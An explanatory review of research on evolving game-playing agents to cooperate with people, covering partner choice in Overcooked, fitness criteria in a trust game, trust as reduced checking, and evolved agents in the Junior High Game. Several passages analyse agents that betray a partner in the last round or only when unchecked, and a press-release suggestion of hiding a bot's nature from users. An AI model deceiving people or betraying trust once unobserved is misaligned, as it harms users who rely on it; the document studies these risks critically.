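Evolving agents with live people avoids errors from an inaccurate stand-in, but most searches need too many games for this to be practical. The scores can also mislead, because, as Liang and colleagues note, a person can make up for a clumsy partner by doing the work alone, which narrows the apparent gap between good and bad agents. A candidate's fitness would also depend partly on its partner's skill and patience, so an agent paired with a beginner could score lower than an equally good agent paired with an expert.

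Asking a person for occasional advice takes much less of their time. In the second half of their study, Hassan and Crandall paused the genetic algorithm every fourth generation and picked the four recent histories on which the population was most divided. Fitter candidates counted for more in this choice. An adviser then named the right move for each history. The algorithm rewrote every genome to match the advice and ranked the candidates by how well they had matched it. The adviser gave 100 pieces of advice in a game of 100,000 moves.

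The researchers simulated the human adviser with fixed strategies and left tests with people to later work. In the prisoner's dilemma, the "informed" adviser recommended tit for tat and the "uninformed" one recommended the reverse. Informed advice raised the average payoff against Q-learning from about 1.5 to nearly 2.0. It made little difference against GIGA-WoLF and didn't significantly help when the genetic algorithm played a copy of itself.

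Bad advice lowered the payoff in some cases, but the algorithm often recovered. In a sample run of a game where both players want the same outcome, the population with bad advice still reached the best result, but much later. The advice had made every genome wrong in the same places, so only mutation could correct those errors.

"Informed" here means likely to earn points. In Chicken, the informed adviser recommended always holding firm. The experiment therefore shows that a little advice can help a search towards higher payoffs with some programs. It doesn't show whether real advisers would give good advice, or whether they would make the resulting agent better with people.

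### Varied partners: the evidence from Overcooked

Researchers now usually use the game Overcooked to study how the choice of partners affects an agent's success with people. Both players receive the same reward for every soup, so neither can gain by cheating the other. The results are therefore about coordination, and don't show whether an agent would be trustworthy if it could gain by letting its partner down.

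*Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse and colleagues, 2021) introduced Fictitious Co-Play, an early and influential method that avoids the expense of collecting human data. The researchers first trained a set of agents by self-play, in which each agent practises with a copy of itself, and saved copies at various stages. They then trained a final agent with all the saved copies, which gave it practice with clumsy, half-trained partners as well as fully trained ones that followed different conventions. People scored significantly higher with this agent than with agents trained by self-play alone or with a model of human play, and they strongly preferred it.

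Self-play partners all try to maximise the same score, but people may want something else. In *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023) describe a kitchen where tomato soup takes many more moves than onion soup, so every self-play partner makes onion soup. When a person who dislikes onions starts a tomato soup, the Fictitious Co-Play agent spoils it. Yu, Gao and colleagues argue that the partners should also include some with preferences that lower the score.

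In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023) report a user study in which people, too, followed several different conventions. The convention that self-play had found worked well in only half of the situations where the choice of convention mattered. Their method, CoMeDi, looks for partners that do well with copies of themselves and badly with each other, since this suggests that they follow different conventions.

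#### Coevolving the partners

Xue, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Heterogeneous Multi-agent Zero-Shot Coordination by Coevolution*, studied kitchens in which the two cooks have different abilities or positions, as a person and a robot might. Their method, MAZE, keeps one population of five agents and another of five partners. In each generation it pairs them at random and trains both members of each pair by reinforcement learning, with a bonus for differing from the rest of their population. It stores the partners in an archive of up to 20, groups the archived partners by how well they scored with each agent, and takes one from each group for the next generation. This keeps partners of different kinds and skill levels in use.

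The researchers also tried keeping the same pairs together throughout. This changed the average scores in a kitchen where each cook is better placed for different jobs.

| Partner in the test | Trained in fixed pairs | Trained in random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play agent | 207.0 | 142.6 |
| Program fitted to human records | 43.5 | 112.0 |

A designer who tested only with self-play agents would have chosen the method that did far worse with the human-like program. Over all four kitchens and four kinds of test partner, random pairing ranked best and fixed pairing worst.

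Xue and colleagues then tested three methods with eight people in the same kitchen, and MAZE scored highest. All three methods did better with people than with the program fitted to human records. The researchers think this is because people understood the task better. If so, scores with the program understated how well the agents work with people, though a fitted model can also overstate it.

#### Generating partners

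A population of five or fifty partners leaves many styles of play uncovered. Liang and colleagues' method, GAMMA, therefore trains a neural network to generate new partners. The network learns from records of play to compress each player's behaviour into a short list of numbers and to reproduce the moves from that list. Changing the numbers produces a new partner, often with a style in between those in the records. The final agent trains with a different generated partner in each game.

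Eighty people recruited online played with the agents in two kitchens. One kitchen, Multi-Strategy Counter, allows both onion and tomato soup, and a wrong ingredient can ruin a dish. An agent trained directly with a varied set of simulated partners scored 64 there, while one trained with partners generated from the same set scored 88.

The generator can't produce behaviour that is missing from its records, a limit Liang and colleagues describe as "garbage in, garbage out". The CoMeDi partners never learned to use tomatoes in this kitchen, so the partners generated from them didn't either. Agents trained with one set or the other did poorly with people.

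Human records were more useful here than the earlier Fictitious Co-Play results had suggested. In the harder kitchen, the best older method trained an agent with a model fitted to human play. The best result in both kitchens came from a version of GAMMA that combined simulated partners with 20 to 50 recorded human games and concentrated on generating partners similar to the people in them. It beat the strongest older method by 60% in one kitchen and 43% in the other, which suggests that a few dozen human games can be worth collecting even when simulated partners are easy to generate.

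#### Searching for difficult partners

GAMMA generates partners at random, including many that the agent can already handle. In *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025) introduced GOAT, which adds a second program that searches for partners with whom the agent does badly.

GOAT searches for partners with high *regret*, which is the partner's score with a copy of itself minus its score with the agent. A partner that scores 100 with its copy and 40 with the agent has a regret of 60, so there is something for the agent to learn. A partner that stands in a corner and does nothing scores 0 with both, so its regret is 0 and the search does not select it. When the researchers searched for the lowest joint score instead, the search settled on useless partners of this kind, because doing nothing gives the lowest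 possible score, and the resulting agent was worse.

A search for partners with high regret can still select saboteurs. A partner could use a handshake to recognise a copy of itself, cooperate with that copy for 100 points, and wreck the game with everyone else so that they score nothing. Its regret would be 100, the highest of any partner. GOAT guards against this by keeping the partner generator fixed. The generator has learned only from cooperative play, and the search can choose among the partners it produces but can't change the generator to produce saboteurs.

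In a study with 40 people, GOAT scored 38% higher than the previous best method in Multi-Strategy Counter. In the other kitchen, its score did not differ significantly from GAMMA's, possibly because both were close to the maximum. The study included GAMMA trained on simulated partners but left out the version that used human games, which had been the strongest in the earlier study. The results therefore don't show whether a more sophisticated search for partners can replace human data.

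Fictitious Co-Play, MAZE, GAMMA and GOAT all train the final agent by reinforcement learning. MAZE comes closest to a genetic algorithm, but its agents pass to the next generation without selection, and it uses neither crossover nor mutation. These studies are therefore evidence about the choice of training partners rather than about genetic algorithms. A genetic algorithm that scored its candidates with a narrow set of partners would very likely have the same problem, because its fitness scores wouldn't measure how well the candidates work with anyone else. How much a genetic algorithm would gain from varied or difficult partners is less certain, because none of these studies used one.

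### Partners who know they are playing a machine

Even a perfect model of how people play with each other might be the wrong stand-in, because people may behave differently with a machine. Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency-efficiency tradeoff in human-machine cooperation*, had participants play with a human or a bot and varied what they told participants about their partner. The bots were better than humans at getting people to cooperate, but this advantage disappeared when people knew that they were playing a bot. These participants continued to cooperate less even after experiencing the bots' cooperative behaviour.

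A partner model fitted to games among people describes how they treat somebody they believe to be human. An agent evolved with such a model might rely on cooperation that it won't get once users know it is a machine. The designer could hide the agent's nature, and the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Human-Machine Interactions*, a press release on the study, suggests that a help desk run by bots might work more efficiently this way. But the cooperation would then depend on deceiving the people whose trust the agent is supposed to earn. The alternative is to collect records from people who know their partner is a machine, which means paying for new experiments.

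The existing records only partly meet this need. Nay and Gilligan used decisions from experiments among people. Of the 66 games that Skaggs and Crandall collected, 19 included bots as well as people. Participants in the GAMMA study knew that their partner was an artificial agent, but Overcooked players have no reason to fear exploitation, so a bias against machines may matter less there than in a game of trust.

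People in the hCAB user study behaved differently from the people in the earlier records. Skaggs and Crandall mention that some participants were quite aggressive. Participants also knew that half the players were bots, though not which ones, and this may have affected their behaviour. The study had no matching set of games among people only, so it can't separate the two explanations.

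## How fitness is scored and what each criterion rewards

Two designers who use the same game, candidates and partners can still breed different agents if they count different results as fitness.

### One game, four agents

Suppose a human and an agent play ten rounds of the trust game, with the human as investor and the agent as trustee. The human gets 10 new points each round and the agent gets none. If the human sends *s* and the agent returns *r*, the round adds 3*s* − *r* to the agent's total and 10 − *s* + *r* to the human's.

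The human sends 5 in the first round, then 10 in every round as long as the agent's last return was at least as large as the amount sent. After a smaller return, the human sends nothing for the rest of the game. Four candidates play with this human:

- Agent A returns nothing.
- Agent B returns a third of the tripled sum, which is exactly what the human sent.
- Agent C returns half of the tripled sum.
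- Agent D plays like B for nine rounds and returns nothing in round 10.

A keeps 15 in the first round and gets nothing after that. The human loses 5 in that round, keeps everything afterwards and finishes with 95. B earns 190, and the human finishes with 100, the same as if they had never sent anything. C earns 142.5 and the human 147.5. D takes 10 more from the human than B does, so D finishes with 200 and the human with 90.

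If *U* is the agent's total and *V* the human's, four common criteria score the candidates as follows.

| Criterion | Formula | A | B | C | D | Selects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | *U* | 15 | 190 | 142.5 | 200 | D |
| Relative payoff | *U* − *V* | −80 | 90 | −5 | 110 | D |
| Joint payoff | *U* + *V* | 110 | 290 | 290 | 290 | B, C or D |
| Lower payoff | min(*U*, *V*) | 15 | 100 | 142.5 | 90 | C |

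(Fitness can also measure something other than points, such as resemblance to recorded human play.)

### Own payoff and relative payoff

D wins on own payoff, and no agent outside this short list could earn more with this human. D returns exactly what the human sent, which is the least that will keep them sending, until round 10, when it keeps everything because no rounds remain. Keeping everything one round earlier would gain 10 points in round 9 but lose the 30 available in round 10. A search that works well will therefore find D or an agent that behaves like it.

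Relative payoff also selects D here, but relative payoff and own payoff often select different strategies. A player who always defects against tit for tat narrowly outscores it but earns far less than it would by cooperating, so own payoff favours cooperation in that match and relative payoff favours defection.

The same conflict appeared in the large tournament that Harper and colleagues held. The program that always defects won about 162 of its 175 matches, while the program with the highest average score won about 48. None of the fifteen highest-scoring programs was among the fifteen that won the most matches. Tit for tat never won a match, because it never defects first.

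Harper and colleagues evolved their best-scoring strategies by selecting for a strategy's own payoff, and these strategies were generally cooperative and did not defect first. Their software could also select for the difference between the two players' payoffs, but they didn't try this. They suspect it would produce more extortionate strategies, which hold the partner's payoff below their own. They also evolved some strategies to take over a population in which successful players multiply. Two of these learned a handshake and won around 137 matches.

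A designer can unintentionally select partly for relative payoff. The population in a genetic algorithm usually stays the same size, so candidates compete to become parents. In coevolution, a candidate's partner is one of these competitors, so lowering the partner's payoff can improve the candidate's own chance of becoming a parent. Hurting a partner that is a person or a fixed program doesn't have this effect, because that partner isn't competing to become a parent.

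Suppose *N* candidates have equal scores under roulette-wheel selection, and one of them gives up a point to make a rival lose *h* points. This spite raises its chance of becoming a parent if *h* is greater than *N* − 1. The rival must lose more than three points in a population of four, but more than 99 in a population of a hundred, so spite is mainly a problem in small populations.

*A dynamic over games drives selfish agents to win-win outcomes* (2019) describes a similar pattern in evolution generally. Selection favours agents that maximise their own payoff when resources are plentiful, because they can expand fastest. When resources are scarce and there are no groups, it favours agents that maximise their payoff relative to others.

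### Joint payoff and the lower payoff

Over ten rounds, the joint payoff is 100 plus twice the total sent. The human sends 95 points to each of B, C and D, so the joint payoff with each is 290. An agent evolved for joint payoff has to keep the human sending points, but its fitness doesn't depend on how it divides the gain or whether it keeps the last 30 points.

Joint payoff can also reward an agent for letting itself be exploited. If a partner always defects, the prisoner's dilemma payoffs used earlier give a joint payoff of 5 when the agent cooperates and 2 when it defects, so selection favours agents that keep cooperating with that partner.

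Using the lower of the two players' payoffs as fitness avoids this. The lower payoff is 0 if only one player cooperates and 1 if both defect, so an agent evolved to maximise it would stop cooperating with a persistent defector. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) considers measuring a group's welfare by its smallest reward, and finds that the prisoner's dilemma then no longer meets the paper's definition of a social dilemma. The definition requires cooperation to improve the group's welfare whatever the others do, but cooperating alone lowers the smallest reward.

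Chicken still meets a weaker version of the definition. With Hassan and Crandall's payoffs, giving way raises the lower of the two players' payoffs from 2 to 4 if the partner holds firm, and from 4 to 6 if the partner also gives way. An agent evolved to maximise this lower payoff would therefore always give way, and a partner could exploit it by holding firm.

In the trust game, scoring agents by the lower of the two payoffs favours C, which most people would probably also choose. But suppose a fifth agent, E, returns 7.5 in the first round, 16.5 in each of the next eight and nothing in the last. The human keeps sending because getting back 16.5 is better than keeping 10. E finishes with 145.5 and the human with 144.5, so E's score is 144.5, compared with 142.5 for C. E therefore ranks above C even though it keeps everything in round 10, because its earlier generosity makes up for the betrayal.

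Any criterion calculated only from the final totals has this weakness, because the totals don't show when the agent returned the money or whether it could have kept it without consequences. In a game like Overcooked, both players receive the same reward, so candidates rank in the same order whether they are scored by own payoff, joint payoff or the lower of the two payoffs. Results from such games can't help a designer choose between these criteria.

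### Group payoff

Under group payoff, each candidate's fitness is the sum of the payoffs of everyone in its group:

*F* = *U*₁ + *U*₂ + … + *U*ₖ, for a group of *k* members.

All members of a team have the same fitness, however much each one earned. Ladley, Wilkinson and Young (2011), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Business*, used a genetic algorithm to compare this with selection on each individual's own payoff. They wanted to know when a firm should reward teams and when it should reward individuals.

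Their population had 64 players in 8 groups of 8. Every player played 200 rounds with each of the other seven in its group. The genomes resembled Axelrod's but took account only of the partner's moves, so they needed just eight replies and three imaginary earlier moves. They compared two ways of forming the next generation:

- Under individual selection, the 32 players with the highest totals survived, and crossover between random pairs of them produced the other 32. The program then shuffled all 64 players into new groups.
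- Under group selection, the four groups with the highest totals survived intact. Crossover between players from these groups, chosen at random and regardless of their own scores, filled the other four groups.

In the study's prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators score 4 each, two defectors score 2 each, and a lone defector scores 5 while its partner scores 1. If all eight members of a group cooperate, each scores 7 × 4 = 28 from one round with every other member, and the group scores 224. If a mutation turns one member into a defector, that member scores 7 × 5 = 35, the other seven score 6 × 4 + 1 = 25 each, and the group's total falls to 210. When the other seven groups still cooperate fully, the defector has the highest score of the 64 players but belongs to the lowest-scoring of the eight groups, so individual selection copies it and group selection removes it.

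In 100 runs of 1,000 generations each, group selection produced higher average payoffs than individual selection in the prisoner's dilemma and in two versions of Chicken. It also produced the highest-scoring individuals, even though individual selection is the method that selects for high individual scores. The stronger version of Chicken shows how this can happen. Two cooperators get 4 points each, a lone defector gets 10 and its partner 1, and two defectors get nothing. A pair therefore earns the most, 11 points, when one member cooperates and the other defects. Individual selection eliminates the low-scoring cooperators and leaves the defectors to play each other for nothing, while group selection keeps both kinds of player.

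Ladley and colleagues then compared group and individual selection on 14,641 games, covering every combination of payoffs from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Group selection gave better average results in games where a player could gain at the group's expense. Individual selection did better in a small set of games where both players benefit from making opposite moves. The rarer move earns more in these games, so selecting the top individuals quickly restores an even balance between the two moves.

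The evolved genomes are less reassuring than the payoffs. The table shows the share of final-generation players whose genomes specified cooperation after each sequence of the partner's moves. Each sequence is written with the oldest move first.

| Partner's last three moves | Group selection | Individual selection |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate, cooperate | 98.9% | 77.6% |
| Defect, cooperate, cooperate | 84.1% | 67.0% |
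| Defect, defect, defect | 55.5% | 30.8% |
| Cooperate, cooperate, defect | 54.1% | 62.3% |
| Cooperate, defect, defect | 49.8% | 48.0% |
| Defect, cooperate, defect | 48.8% | 53.4% |

Ladley and colleagues first cite the last two rows as evidence that group selection breeds players that are ready to retaliate, but later say that these entries look random because selection hardly acts on them. The later explanation seems right, because random entries would also give about 50%, and unused replies drifted in the same way in the populations that Smucker and colleagues studied. If a person tested such an agent by defecting once, selection would have had little influence on its reply.

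Group payoff also makes it hard to tell free riders from members who make sacrifices. Both may have low individual scores, and both survive if their group does well. Ladley and colleagues suggest combining group and individual rewards, but leave the right mixture to future work.

Even very strong competition between groups may not produce the best mix of players. *Analysis of Multilevel Replicator Dynamics for General Two-Strategy Social Dilemmas* (2019) includes prisoner's dilemmas in which a group's average payoff is highest when some members defect, in one case when 62.5% cooperate. As competition between groups grows without limit in this model, the average payoff rises only to that of an all-cooperator group, which is lower than that of the best mix.

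A designer evolving an agent to work with people must first decide who belongs to the group. In Ladley and colleagues' study, every player was a candidate, so everyone's gains and losses counted towards some group's fitness. If a designer groups eight trust-game agents and adds up only the agents' earnings, eight copies of D score 1,600 and eight copies of C score 1,140. Group payoff therefore selects D, which betrays the human in the last round. If the designer also adds the humans' earnings, the total becomes joint payoff and the two groups tie.

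### Several objectives at once

A designer can keep the agent's and the human's payoffs as separate objectives instead of adding them together. One candidate *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The candidates that no other candidate dominates form the *Pareto front*.

With *U* and *V* as objectives, B dominates A, because both the agent and the human do better with B. None of B, C and D dominates another, because in any pair of them, the one that is better for the agent is worse for the human. Multi-objective selection therefore keeps all three, and the designer chooses among them.

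Using a weighted sum, *wU* + (1 − *w*)*V*, would fix that choice in advance. C scores highest if the human's points count for more than the agent's (*w* below 0.5), and D scores highest if the agent's count for more. At exactly 0.5 all three tie. B never scores highest alone, so a search using a weighted sum would not specifically preserve it.

Sheybani, Izquierdo and Roth (2020), in *Evolving Dyadic Strategies for a Cooperative Physical Task*, used multi-objective selection to evolve pairs of simulated agents that move an egg together by pushing on it from opposite sides. The difference between their pushes moves the egg, and the weaker push squeezes it. They drop the egg if the squeeze falls below 0.1 newtons and crush it if the squeeze exceeds 1 newton. One agent therefore has to keep the squeeze steady while the other pushes harder to steer, and the path is designed so that they must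 keep swapping roles.

The researchers gave each agent a ready-made controller for each role and evolved only the rules for switching between them. These rules depend on what an agent can see of the path and the egg's position, and on the force it feels. One genome described both members of a pair. Each pair received five scores, and lower was better on all of them:

- how far the egg strayed from its path
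- how far the squeezing force went outside the safe range
- the first agent's effort
- the second agent's effort
- how jerky the forces were

The two agents' efforts counted separately so that the search would preserve both altruistic and selfish agents. A pair in which one agent did nearly all the work could still survive because the other agent's effort was very low.

In each generation, 500 pairs produced 500 new candidates, and the NSGA-II algorithm cut the 1,000 back to 500. It first selects the Pareto front, then the Pareto front of the remaining candidates, and so on until it has 500. If the last front has too many candidates to fit, it selects those that differ most from their neighbours, which helps keep the population varied.

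The researchers evolved five such populations for 100 generations each, testing about 250,000 pairs. Before studying the Pareto front, they had to remove pairs that followed the path worse than if they had done nothing, and pairs whose force penalty was worse than the penalty for breaking the egg at every moment. Such failures can reach the front because a candidate needs only one outstanding score, such as for very low effort, to avoid being dominated. This becomes easier with more objectives. If the objectives were unrelated, the chance that one of two random candidates dominated the other would be 1 in 2 with two objectives and 1 in 16 with five.

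After filtering, 32,772 pairs remained. In 90% of them, the agent that worked less put in at least three quarters of the other's effort. Pairs that followed the path badly shared the work just as evenly, and Sheybani and colleagues think the even split probably comes from the task and the controllers they supplied. An even split is therefore poor evidence that selection has favoured fairness, at least when the task itself pushes agents towards sharing the work evenly. Taking opposite roles was a better guide to performance. Some pairs did so most of the time and others rarely, and the pairs that were best at both steering and protecting the egg all did it to a high degree.

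Sheybani and colleagues present their results as hypotheses about how people share such tasks, and they did not test any human pairs. Each agent evolved with one fixed partner. The pairs that coordinated their roles best tended to have similar rules for starting to steer, so an agent from such a pair may depend on a partner with similar rules.

### Trust as reduced checking

All of these criteria score results rather than trust. Researchers often measure trust by the amount an investor sends, or by how much the players cooperate. In *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines*, Han, Perret and Powers (2020) instead treat trust as checking a partner less. For example, people often stop counting their change in a shop that has always given the right amount. They object that the usual trust game measures a willingness to take blind risks, because its players are strangers who meet only once.

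Their model is a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which it costs something to find out what the partner did. Mutual cooperation pays 1 each and mutual defection 0, while a lone defector gets 2 and its partner −1. A check costs ε = 0.25, and a game lasts 50 rounds on average. Five strategies compete:

- Two unconditional strategies always cooperate or always defect, and never check.
- Tit for tat checks every round.
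- The *trust-based cooperator* starts as tit for tat. Once the partner's cooperative moves outnumber its defections by θ = 3, it cooperates without checking in most rounds, and checks with probability *p* = 0.25. If a check reveals a defection, it goes back to tit for tat.
- The *trust-based defector* cooperates until it has earned this trust, then defects for the rest of the game.

With a partner that always cooperates, tit for tat earns 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 a round. Over *r* rounds, the trust-based cooperator makes an average of θ + *p*(*r* − θ) checks, so it earns

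1 − ε[θ + *p*(*r* − θ)] / *r*

a round. With the values above, that is 14.75 checks in 50 rounds and a payoff of about 0.93. Trust pays here because it saves the cost of checking.

The saving is risky because a trust-based defector, once it starts defecting, does so an average of about 1/*p* = 4 times before it is exposed, including the defection that the check finds. If the trusting player checked only once in 25 rounds, the average would be about 21 defections in a 50-round game. Han and colleagues found that an intermediate amount of trust did best, because players that checked too often wasted points and those that checked too rarely encouraged trust-based defectors.

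To see which strategies spread, the study simulated 100 players who tend to copy more successful ones. The model uses imitation rather than a genetic algorithm, but the payoffs serve as fitness. The trust-based cooperator was the most common strategy when a check cost up to about 0.3. At higher costs, unconditional defection took over. When the stakes were very high and the game short, the trust-based defector dominated, because one betrayal was worth more than the cooperation it ended.

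*Disentangling trust from cooperation* (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2025) measures cooperation by how often players cooperate, and trust by the share of the population using strategies that check less after a good record. Measuring them separately let the researchers ask whether trust increases cooperation, which would be impossible if an agent counted as trusting whenever it cooperated.

In the prisoner's dilemma, adding the two trust-based strategies raised cooperation at every checking cost tested. In the stag hunt, where cooperating is the best reply to a cooperator, the trust-based cooperator was also common but made little difference. Tit for tat was enough to start cooperation, and unconditional cooperators then did well without checking anyone.

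Perret and colleagues also let players defect by accident. Two tit-for-tat players can fall into retaliation after one mistake, while a trusting player often misses the mistake because it wasn't checking. With such errors, trust increased cooperation even in the stag hunt. In the prisoner's dilemma, trust helped most when about 2–3% of moves were mistakes.

The model fixes θ and *p* in advance, and lost trust never returns. The measure is simple enough to use with people, who could pay to see whether a partner cooperated or whether a chatbot's answer was right. Perret and colleagues cite one experiment with a repeated trust game in which people checked less when checking cost money, and less in later rounds. This fits how the trust-based cooperator behaves, but it doesn't show how people would treat an evolved agent.

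### What the measure misses about trustworthiness

A count of checks measures the person's behaviour, so it is only indirect evidence of whether the agent is trustworthy. A person who discovers a betrayal starts checking again, so an agent that betrays early goes unchecked for fewer rounds. In the 50-round game, a trust-based cooperator leaves a partner that always cooperates unchecked for about 35 rounds, and one that defects as soon as it can for about 3. But it also leaves a partner that defects only in the last round unchecked for about 35. Similarly, B and D behave identically for the first nine rounds of the trust game, so a human who checked their returns would have no reason to trust one less than the other before the last round.

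If a designer used the human's trust as fitness, selection would therefore favour agents that lead people to stop checking. An agent could do this by being trustworthy, or equally well by betraying people only when they are unlikely to find out or when it is too late for them to respond.

People may also check less for reasons unrelated to trust. Someone who always defects has no use for checks, so they make none. If the price of a check rises, people may check less even though their opinion of the partner hasn't changed. The measure also depends on knowing a player's whole strategy, which a simulation provides but an experiment usually doesn't.

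Distrust can reduce checking too. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to people deciding whether to use an AI system and developers deciding whether to make it safe. Under one strategy, a user gives up on a developer after several unsafe rounds and then checks only occasionally whether things have improved. This user could check as rarely as a trusting one, so the measure must account for whether the person is still using the system.

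Bashir and colleagues score the two sides separately, which makes the gap between trust and trustworthiness easy to see. A developer saves a cost *c* by making an unsafe system and pays a penalty *v* for it. An unsafe system gives the user a fraction μ of the benefit of a safe one, and μ is negative if the system does more harm than good. Three outcomes can be stable:

| Users | Developers | Condition |
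|---|---|---|
| Never use the system | Make it unsafe | μ < 0 |
| Always use it, without checking | Make it unsafe | μ > 0 and *v* < *c* |
| Always use it, without checking | Make it safe | *v* > *c* |

Users behave the same way in the second and third outcomes. Suppose a safe system is worth 4 points to a user and an unsafe one 0.8. Even an unsafe system is better than none, while checking loses the user points and may lead them to stop using something mildly useful. The users aren't making a mistake, but their willingness to use the system without checking doesn't show whether it is safe.

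Less checking can also make the other side less trustworthy. Bashir and colleagues studied a case where the penalty was weak and unsafe systems were harmful. They found that developers settled on safety when checking was a small burden for users. When the burden was moderate, behaviour cycled: users stopped checking safe systems, developers began to cut corners, and users who checked became common again. When the burden was high, most users at first adopted the system without checking, developers took advantage, and users eventually stopped using it.

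To score trustworthiness, a designer would have to look at what the agent does when it could let its partner down without consequences. In the trust game, this happens in round 10, where B returns a third, C returns half, and A and D return nothing. The designer can see this during evolution because the program records every return, whether or not the partner checked it. People who use the finished agent see only the results of their own checks.

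## What evolved agents do with programs and with people

One of the few experiments in which people played with evolved agents used the Junior High Game. Skaggs and colleagues also tested the same kind of agent against programs written to rob it, which revealed a weakness that had been only faintly visible in the games with people.

### How the Junior High Game works

Every player has a popularity score and tries to raise it. In each round a player divides its tokens, two for every player in the game, between keeping them, giving them to others and attacking others. A popular player's tokens count for more. With the values that Skaggs and colleagues used, the equations of the game reduce to

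new popularity = 0.8 × old popularity + 0.2 × (kept + received + taken − lost).

- *Kept* is 0.95 × the share of tokens the player keeps × its popularity.
- *Received* is 1.3 × the share of tokens another player gives it × that player's popularity, added up over all givers. The giver gets nothing directly.
- *Taken* and *lost* depend on strength. An attacker's strength is the share of tokens it uses × its popularity, and the victim's defence is the share it keeps × its popularity. If the attackers' combined strength *A* is greater than the defence *D*, the victim loses 1.6 × (*A* − *D*) and the attackers divide that amount in proportion to their strength. Otherwise the attack achieves nothing.

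The table shows what happens in one round to a player with a popularity of 100 when everyone else also has 100.

| What the player does with all its tokens | Popularity afterwards |
|---|---|
| Exchanges them with a partner who does the same | 106 |
| Keeps them | 99 |
| Gives them away and gets nothing back | 80 |
| Attacks a player who keeps nothing | 112 |
| Attacks a player who keeps everything | 80 |

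Attacking an undefended player is the quickest way to gain popularity, but it only moves popularity from one player to another, while trade creates more of it. Two players who exchanged everything with each other for 30 rounds would have 574 points each, while a player who kept everything would have fallen to 74.

People tend to form groups in this game, and the groups fight. In one game among seven experienced players, two trading groups had formed by round 9. A member of the smaller group attacked someone in the larger one in round 13, the victim's friends joined the retaliation, and by round 17 the smaller group was powerless. All seven could have become very popular if they had given equally to one another throughout.

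### The agent and its ninety settings

The community agent follows the same three steps in every round. It starts by sorting the players into groups according to who has helped or attacked whom. It then considers changes to its own group, such as adding a player, dropping one or merging with another group, and scores each possible group on five things:

- how well the group holds together
- how close its strength is to the strength the agent wants
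- how prominent the agent would be in it
- how much its members give to the agent
- how much they return each other's gifts

The agent picks the group with the highest weighted score. In the last step, it decides how many tokens to keep for defence, whether to attack anyone, and how much to give each member of the chosen group. It can attack to avenge itself or a friend, or to weaken outsiders without provocation. Fourteen settings control these attacks.

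The genome holds three versions of thirty settings, ninety values in all, so that an agent can behave differently depending on its popularity. The agent uses one version when its popularity is below 75% of the average, another when it is above 125%, and the third in between.

Evolution started from random values, and fitness combined an agent's popularity with its standing relative to the other players. After 200 generations of 200 games each, the best performers became the agents that people played with.

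### Eighteen games with people

All 24 participants had played the game before. Each played three games of 21 to 25 rounds: one with two agents and six people, one with four of each, and one with six agents and two people. They knew that about half of the other players would be bots, but not which ones. Their pay rose with their final popularity.

People finished slightly more popular than the agents on average, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.132). The agents did worst in the games where people were in the majority. The comparison uses 72 final scores for each side, all from the same 18 games and 24 people, so a real difference of moderate size could easily have gone undetected.

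The similar averages came from quite different styles of play. The table gives the share of tokens that each side put to each use.

| Player | Kept | Attacked with | Gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents, all | 37.07% | 0.08% | 62.85% |
| Agents, when poor | 63.07% | 0.43% | 36.49% |
| People, all | 15.82% | 8.38% | 75.80% |
| People, when poor | 23.58% | 12.23% | 64.20% |

Each player had 16 tokens a round. Across all 18 games, the agents used only about 20 tokens for attacks, while people used more than 2,000. People tended to end up either very popular or very unpopular, while the agents mostly finished in the middle. Games with more agents tended to have higher average popularity and less inequality, as expected when fewer players attack.

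So the agents were good trading partners but less useful in a fight. In a game with four people and four agents, one person attacked another in round 7. The victim had two friends, a person and an agent, but only the person struck back at the attacker in the following rounds. Two other agents in that game traded for a long time with a person who grew strong by occasionally attacking outsiders. They gave this partner less after each attack, but never treated the partner's growing power as a danger to themselves.

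The experiment measured popularity and the use of tokens. It can't show whether people trusted the agents, because the participants didn't know which players were agents.

### Two thieves

Skaggs and colleagues wrote a program called a CAT ("conspiring autonomous thief") to see what happens when a group has to defend itself. In the first round, a thief keeps all its tokens so that other thieves can recognise it. After that, the thieves pick the weakest player outside their own group, take enough to bring that player's popularity to zero, and keep any tokens left over.

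Under the game's rules, two thieves are very dangerous to players who only trade. If everyone has 100 points and both thieves spend all their tokens on one trader, the trader drops to 42 in a single round, even if a partner is still giving it everything, and each thief rises to 112.

The researchers put two thieves in a society with eight community agents and recorded the average popularity after 30 rounds.

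| Agents' settings | Thieves present during evolution? | Agents | Thieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved from random values | No | 15.7 | 146.6 |
| Evolved from random values | Yes | 71.5 | 65.3 |
| Set by hand to defend friends | (not evolved) | 262.4 | 13.2 |
| Evolved from the hand-set values | No | 9.4 | 144.9 |
| Evolved from the hand-set values | Yes | 19.6 | 125.1 |

The agents in the top row evolved in the same way as those that had played with people. Those agents had performed about as well as the participants, but that result did not show that two determined programs could ruin them.

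Keeping every token protected the agents that evolved alongside thieves. When two thieves at 100 spend all their tokens robbing a hoarder at 100, each thief falls to 96, which leaves them worse off than doing nothing would. But hoarders can't grow either, and 71.5 is close to what a player who started at 100 and kept everything would have left.

The hand-set agents took losses at first, and several lost much of their popularity. All survived, broke the thieves' power and then traded freely.

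### Why selection removed the defence

Skaggs and colleagues blame the loss of this defence on scoring each agent by its own success.

If an agent with 100 points alone attacks a thief that has 112 points and keeps all its tokens, it does no damage and gains nothing, because its strength is below the thief's defence. The attacker wastes its tokens, and the friends who would have received them may give less in return. If seven such agents each spend half their tokens on the thief, their combined strength is 350 and the thief loses 76 points in one round. Defending against thieves works only if enough agents take part, and Skaggs and colleagues likewise found that it took many members with this behaviour to disarm the thieves.

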